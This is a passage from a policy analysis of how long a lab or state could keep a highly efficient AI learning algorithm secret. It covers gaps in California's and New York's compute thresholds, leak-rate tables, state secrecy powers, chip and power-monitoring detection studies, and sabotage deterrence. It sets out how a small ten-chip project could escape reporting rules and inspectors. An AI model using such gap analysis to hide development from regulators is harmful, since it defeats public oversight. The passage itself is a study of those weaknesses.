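| Two weeks on ten data-centre chips (Byrnes's expectation) | About 10²² | 1/8,000 |
| Twenty years at Byrnes's upper bound for the brain | 6 × 10²² | 1/1,600 |
| A human lifetime, according to a commenter on Byrnes's essay | 3 × 10²³ | 1/330 |
| The first automated researcher, if it learned as efficiently as people (Davidson and Houlden) | 10²⁴ | 1/100 |
| Early versions that need 1,000 lifetimes (Greenblatt) | 6 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ | 0.6 to 3 times |

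Ten chips would have to run for more than 300 years to reach the threshold. A laboratory counts as a frontier developer because of its large language models, but its reporting duties don't cover its small ones, although the law encourages reports of incidents involving them. The law also defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, so a company might argue that a system that learned mostly from its own experience isn't one.

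The law would apply if the laboratory built its new system on top of a large language model, because that model's training would count. It might also apply once the laboratory scaled up. A million copies, each using a whole RTX 4090, would perform 10²⁶ operations in two weeks. If the laboratory merged what the copies learned into a single model, it would probably have a frontier model by then, though its lawyers could dispute whether learning on the job counts as training.

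SB 53's whistleblower rules go further, because they cover dangers from any foundation model that a frontier developer works on, however little computation it took. But the new protection covers only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, and a laboratory could keep them away from the project. Other staff can still report violations of the law, but secretly training a model below the threshold doesn't violate SB 53.

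Lawmakers knew they were leaving smaller models out, since a California Assembly committee analysis lists their exclusion among the changes that narrowed the bill. Another change removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the bill covers. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, and the legislature would then have to act on them.

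New York will enforce its RAISE Act from January 2027. According to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the act now has the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's law and also requires a confidential summary every three months. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so a secret project in San Francisco could fall outside it. It has no whistleblower protections, and it exempts universities doing academic research, even if they reach the computing threshold.

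New York is also setting up an office that can add reporting requirements without a new law. If the office's powers extend to models below the threshold, New York could respond faster than California. In both states the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every 18 hours.

The White House accord of September 2026 is broader and weaker. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the six companies that signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised internal controls, independent audits and board oversight. The promises apply to "frontier AI systems" and create no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. The companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December.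 Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that they also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

An auditor with access to the whole company might find a small project that the state laws don't cover. But an auditor hired by the company may see only the systems it lists, and the company could claim that a model trained on ten chips isn't a frontier system. If the January standards define the term by training computation, as the two states do, they will leave the same gap. For now, then, a laboratory could probably keep efficient general learning from the authorities for as long as it trained the system with little computation, used it only internally and had no serious accident. But if Greenblatt is right about the first versions, the first full training run might use enough computation to qualify as a frontier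 system.

### Would the secret last long enough?

A rival frontier laboratory with similar staff and chips would need about as long to build the system, once it had the algorithm, as the discoverer did. The two building times then cancel out. The discoverer reaches its aim first if the secret lasts longer than the time it needs after its own system works. The earlier made-up rates, 1.7 leaks or rediscoveries a year under ordinary security and 0.7 under strict security, give these chances:

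| Aim or view of takeoff | Time needed after the first system works | Ordinary security | Strict security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, if one training run is enough | About 3 weeks | 91% | 96% |
| Safety work by one company (Greenblatt) | 2 to 9 months | 75% to 28% | 89% to 59% |
| Bostrom's example | 6 months | 43% | 70% |
| A year-long takeoff, as in *AI 2027* | 1 year | 18% | 50% |
| Lifland's later median | 2 years | 3% | 25% |
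| A company in Christiano's world | 13 years | Almost none | Almost none |

The figures for strict security are probably too hopeful. They apply only if the laboratory was already this secure on the day of the discovery, but Delaney and Acharya noted that in 2025 Google described Gemini 2.5 as aligned with only the second-lowest of RAND's five security levels. The figures are also based on a rate of just one independent discovery every two years. If competitors with equally good AI would find the algorithm at a rate of two a year, the lead would have a 33% chance of lasting six months under strict security and an 11% chance of lasting a year.

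If takeoff took a few weeks, a laboratory would probably finish before a rival learned the algorithm. It might also finish before its next quarterly summary was due, so even a law without a compute threshold could come too late. If takeoff took two years or more, at least one competitor would probably have the algorithm well before the end, and lawmakers would have time to change the threshold. The secret matters most to a laboratory that needs two to nine months for safety work, because it might get that time only with good security.

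## What if a state found it or took it over?

A state can send people to prison for revealing the algorithm, tell others in the country to stop looking for it, and pay for years of work without selling anything. It can also give the result straight to its armed forces. But foreign spies watch governments more closely than they watch universities, and a rival state that learns of the project may try to destroy it.

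State agencies sometimes make a discovery first, as GCHQ did with its cipher. At a workshop described in *USG Role in Advanced AI Development*, six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy gave a median 34% chance that a project led by the US government would build the first AI able to speed up AI research tenfold. An algorithm that trains on ten chips doesn't need a government's money, so a state seems less likely to discover it than that figure suggests, but a state could still take it over from whoever did.

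### What only a state can do

The US government can classify information that it owns, produces or controls, and someone with access who reveals it can go to prison. A company can only sue, usually after a rival has learned the secret. A government can also look into applicants' debts and friendships, house staff on a guarded site and refuse to let them travel. China may already do some of this at private companies. The Information reported in March 2025 that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports.

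A government can commandeer chips too. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that just putting a country's computing power under one organisation would bring larger training runs forward by about a year. Efficient general learning might not need such large training runs, but a government that had requisitioned a million chips could run a million systems as soon as training ended, while a small team would first have to earn the money for them or steal them.

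The armed forces matter because a state starts much closer to military dominance than a company does. Suppose a company needs to be 1,000 times as capable as its rivals, while a state with missiles, satellites and spies needs only a 64-fold advantage. The state then needs four fewer doublings:

log₂(1,000 ÷ 64) ≈ 4

That saves about six weeks if ability doubles every 11 days, and four years if it doubles every year.

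### What a state project costs

Security on this scale slows research and discourages researchers from joining. In *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper against racing to build superintelligence, Katzke and Futerman (2024) warn that isolated networks and intense surveillance may put off the best people. Many of the leading AI researchers in the United States come from abroad, and security clearances normally go only to citizens. Katzke and Futerman add that concentrating the work in a few places makes it easier for an enemy to destroy in one attack.

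A state project also involves more people. Guards, budget officials, lawyers and members of oversight committees needn't understand the algorithm, but they will know that something important is going on, which gives a spy somewhere to start.

The spies would also be better than those a start-up has to worry about. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, the strongest cyber-espionage organisations have more than 1,000 staff and can run operations that last for years. They might attack a project's computers, recruit people at every level of its staff and tamper with its hardware, all at once. RAND designed its fifth security level to resist such an attacker, but that level can take years to set up. Eight unknown academics would have far worse security, but they might still be safer at first because nobody has heard of them.

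### Taking over somebody else's discovery

The United States can keep private inventions secret under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. The Patent Office shows sensitive applications to the defence agencies. If an agency thinks publication would harm national security, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to tell nobody. An order lasts up to a year, but the office can keep renewing it, and an inventor who disobeys risks two years in prison. About 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s.

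Secrecy orders cover inventions in patent applications, so they would miss a team that never applies for a patent. They can also backfire. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received an order covering a cipher device. He and the university protested publicly, which made many more people aware of his work, and the government withdrew the order within about two months.

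A stricter American law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In March 1979 the government used this law to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information. No such law covers learning algorithms. Congress could pass one, but courts have rejected similar limits on publishing ciphers.

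In practice, a government would probably offer a company money and protection, and most companies would accept. The bigger problem is that others may already have the algorithm by then. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, says that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the American frontier laboratories, though nobody outside the intelligence services can check this. But even if a company had held the algorithm for only six months under ordinary security before officials stepped in, the made-up rate of 1.7 leaks or rediscoveries a year would give a 57% chance that somebody else already had it.

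Some of those leaks would matter less to the government than to the company. If an Anthropic employee explained the algorithm to someone at OpenAI, Anthropic would lose its lead, but the United States could bring OpenAI into the project and keep its own lead.

### Asking laboratories to stop looking

The American government recently had to decide how to handle private companies' discoveries. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to them and decided not to publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries.

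The New York Times had reported two days earlier that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this cryptography research. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, adds that the agency wanted a small team to do any further work in close coordination with it. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, dates the private talks to the summer and says that Google had reported similar progress, though to a lesser extent. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. It was unclear whether every company had paused.

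The NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 8 December 2026). In their statement, the companies don't mention a request, though they do argue against slowing legitimate research.

If the reports are right, several companies and at least two government bodies kept the matter quiet for months. The methods are still private. A false rumour that Anthropic had broken a major cipher got out first, followed by the news that AI could find weaknesses in ciphers. If the secret had been a learning algorithm, news that it existed would have been enough to start rivals searching.

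The government also had more reason to warn the public than it would with a learning algorithm, because users can protect themselves by switching to newer ciphers. Those ciphers were designed to withstand quantum computers, and the weaknesses don't affect them. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to switch their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. People have no similar way to protect themselves against a rival's better learning algorithm.

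A pause in domestic research would make independent discovery less likely, which a company cannot achieve through better security. Suppose domestic groups account for 60% of the chance that someone else finds the algorithm. If the state persuades them all to stop, or hires them, the illustrative rate of independent discovery falls from 0.5 a year to 0.2. But officials would have to tell researchers what to stop looking for, and suddenly declaring brain-like learning off limits would give them a strong hint about where to look.

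The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, opposes slowing such research. She accepts that researchers should be careful about how they disclose dangerous findings, but argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of laboratories, so a pause doesn't stop adversaries from making them too (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). The companies cite her argument and point out that American laboratories aren't the only ones.

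All of them have an interest in the research continuing, since Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Still, the discoveries support her. If two companies separately found weaknesses in the same few months, a third with similar models probably can too. Chinese models have recently trailed American ones by about seven months on average, so a pause that covered only American companies might be effective for roughly that long before Chinese companies caught up.

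The episode also suggests that the US government sees more of the laboratories' work than the published rules require. According to VandeHei, the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several. A frontier laboratory that submitted an efficient general learner for testing might soon have the government as a partner, but a university group would have no reason to submit anything.

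### China's draft controls

China is trying to keep some of its AI technology at home. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but leaves foreigners free to use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. ChinaTalk reported that, until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance.

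The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and American export rules also exclude published information. If a researcher in either country posts the algorithm before officials understand its importance, the export rules won't cover it. This could easily happen in China, where the leading AI companies publish a great deal.

But Beijing sometimes acts without waiting for a list. In spring 2026 it blocked an American company from buying Manus, a start-up of Chinese origin that had moved to Singapore. The Spectator Australia notes that the authorities did not say which law the deal broke. After seeing that, the founders of a small company with an unusual algorithm would probably tell the government about it before they told a foreign investor.

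### Would rivals notice?

Most research on finding secret AI projects assumes that they are enormous. Their size is often measured in H100s, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, a load large enough for inspectors to look for on the electricity grid. At that rate, ten chips draw 13 kilowatts, about as much as two home chargers for electric cars.

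Even large projects can be hard to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that investigators might fail to trace about a million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced. It concludes that hiding a site with 100,000 H100s would be difficult, but that nobody could rule it out. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had already taken between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of the country's total.

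Someone could also put a data centre under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a working one might stay completely hidden, but satellites would probably spot the ships and yards used to build it. Crews would have to keep visiting, because big training runs need a lot of hands-on maintenance.

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) is the most useful study for estimating how long a project could hide. It considers a training run split among small groups of chips, each behind the electricity meter of a larger business. About 235,000 sites in the United States could each hide 16 chips. If the run needs 130 of these sites, inspectors who choose sites at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 130 within two years, with fewer than 3,000 inspections a year.

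A project with ten chips needs only one site. Over two years, the same 3,000 inspections a year would have about a 2.6% chance of finding it:

6,000 ÷ 235,000 ≈ 0.026

A 95% chance of finding the chips within two years would take about 112,000 inspections a year, and the chips might be in an ordinary office outside the 235,000 sites. Two years is also far too slow if training takes a couple of weeks.

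Inspectors would have a better chance once the state began running millions of copies. But a state could run them in known data centres, and then inspectors would have to work out what the chips were doing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests whether a power meter could reveal concealed training. Watching for longer catches most operators who try to disguise training by varying the work, but the test would miss 25 of the concealed runs however long inspectors watched.

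Plan A, the proposed deal to delay superintelligence and open up AI research, also relies on counting chips. In AI 2040's *Plan A*, countries accept "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each can destroy the others' data centres. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that inspectors could track down 98.5% of existing chips, and Rodriguez and Cox conclude that a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with open projects.

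Readers of *Additional research for Plan A* questioned that. They quoted the plan's estimate that China could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States clear evidence, if it started a year before the deal. One reader put the median at 1.5 million H100-equivalents and pointed out that a brain may need only about one H100 of computing power. A covert project could then simulate a brain at 100 times human speed and give it 25 years of experience in three months.

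One reply in defense of the plan was that it holds back algorithmic progress and lets computing power grow because algorithms spread to covert projects and chips don't. That would help if every useful algorithm came from the open projects, but not if the covert project found efficient general learning by itself, and the reader had asked what would prevent that.

Spies and informers can reveal a project regardless of how many chips it uses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates human sources, including whistleblowers and interviews by inspectors, as highly feasible within a year. A rival might also notice that several well-known researchers have stopped publishing and moved to the same small town. People are probably the only good source of warning about a ten-chip project, and a state project employs more people than a start-up does.

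### Sabotage and war

A rival that did notice might attack. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued this in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They think a state about to get superintelligence endangers its rivals whether it keeps control of the system or loses it, so the rivals have good reason to interfere, first with covert attacks that spoil training runs and eventually with physical attacks on data centres. In their view, each state knows this and holds back. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

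Katzke and Futerman think the same fears could start a war. In their view, a state can't win a race for superintelligence, because rivals who can spy on the project will keep up with it, and rivals who can't may attack before it finishes. A nuclear power would be especially alarmed if it thought the system could disable its missiles, since it would then have no way to deter anyone. They see only three ways to avoid this danger: rivals might not realise what superintelligence means, they might think they were winning, or the leader might hide its progress.

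They think a project is unlikely to stay hidden, because rivals could monitor energy use, infrastructure, supply chains and researchers' activities. If Byrnes is right about the hardware, the first three would reveal almost nothing. A state might then finish its system before anyone knew there was something to attack. But every other government would also know that a project could be hidden, so a state without one couldn't prove it, and its rivals might act on a false alarm.

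Sabotage would also achieve less against a compact algorithm. The Gladstone report, according to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, describes an attack that might cost as little as $20,000 and disable a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year. China could prolong the damage by delaying spare parts. A project running a compact algorithm that lost ten chips could buy ten more the same week. To stop it, an attacker would have to target the people who understood the algorithm, as Israel has done with Iranian nuclear scientists.

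History suggests that states attack less readily than the theory implies. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, but neither country could respond with nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964 and decided against it. The Soviet Union responded to the American bomb by building its own. Attacks can also make the next project harder to find, and some historians think the 1981 raid led Iraq to start a larger, secret programme.

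These cases don't settle the matter, because none of those governments thought a rival's first success would leave them permanently helpless. The more a government believes the leader will gain a decisive strategic advantage, the stronger its reasons to attack early. If it expects gradual progress, it can spend the money on catching up instead.

Katzke and Futerman would rather see states agree not to race. They give a game in which two states get 10 points each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing, although their printed table has those two payoffs the wrong way round. Holding back is the better choice if p, the chance that the other state also holds back, satisfies

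10p > 2p + (1 − p)

That means p must be above 1/9, or about 11%, so even a suspicious state should agree. But the numbers are only illustrative, and if racing alone were worth 9 points instead of 2, p would have to be above 50%. An agreement would also need inspections, and inspectors would again face the problem of finding ten chips.

### A state's lead compared with a company's

If we adjust the earlier made-up leak rates for a state, the rate for staff stays at the strict 0.1 a year. The rate for theft triples to 0.15, because more spies are interested, and the rate for inference from products and publication drops to zero. If independent discovery stays at 0.5, the total is 0.75, slightly worse than the total for a company with strict security. If the state stops the search at home and independent discovery falls to 0.2, the total is 0.45.

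| Time since discovery | Company, ordinary security | Company, strict security | State that stops the search at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 43% | 70% | 80% |
| 1 year | 18% | 50% | 64% |
| 2 years | 3% | 25% | 41% |
| 3 years | Under 1% | 12% | 26% |

With these numbers, guards and prison sentences barely compensate for the extra spies. Most of the state's advantage comes from its power over other people who might find the algorithm. A small country with few AI researchers would gain much less from this power than the United States or China would.

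If a state takes over after six months of ordinary security, the secret has a 34% chance of still being safe a year after the discovery and a 22% chance after two years. Those figures assume the new security works from the first day, which it wouldn't if the government had to build the secure site first.

The required lead differs even more. In the earlier example of Christiano's gradual world, a large state needed about two years and a company 13. The state has a 41% chance of keeping the secret for two years, which could matter a great deal, while the company has almost no chance of keeping it for 13. The state's lead could also help safety work, for which Greenblatt allows one to three years with American government support. The state in the table has a 64% chance of keeping the secret for one year and a 26% chance for three, but safety would benefit only if the state were willing to spend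 that time on it despite its generals' worries about China.

If takeoff is fast, a state's advantages hardly matter. A company that needs three weeks after its first system works would probably finish before officials had agreed on what it had built. A government could use its powers in time only if it had found the algorithm itself or had people inside the laboratory before the training run began.
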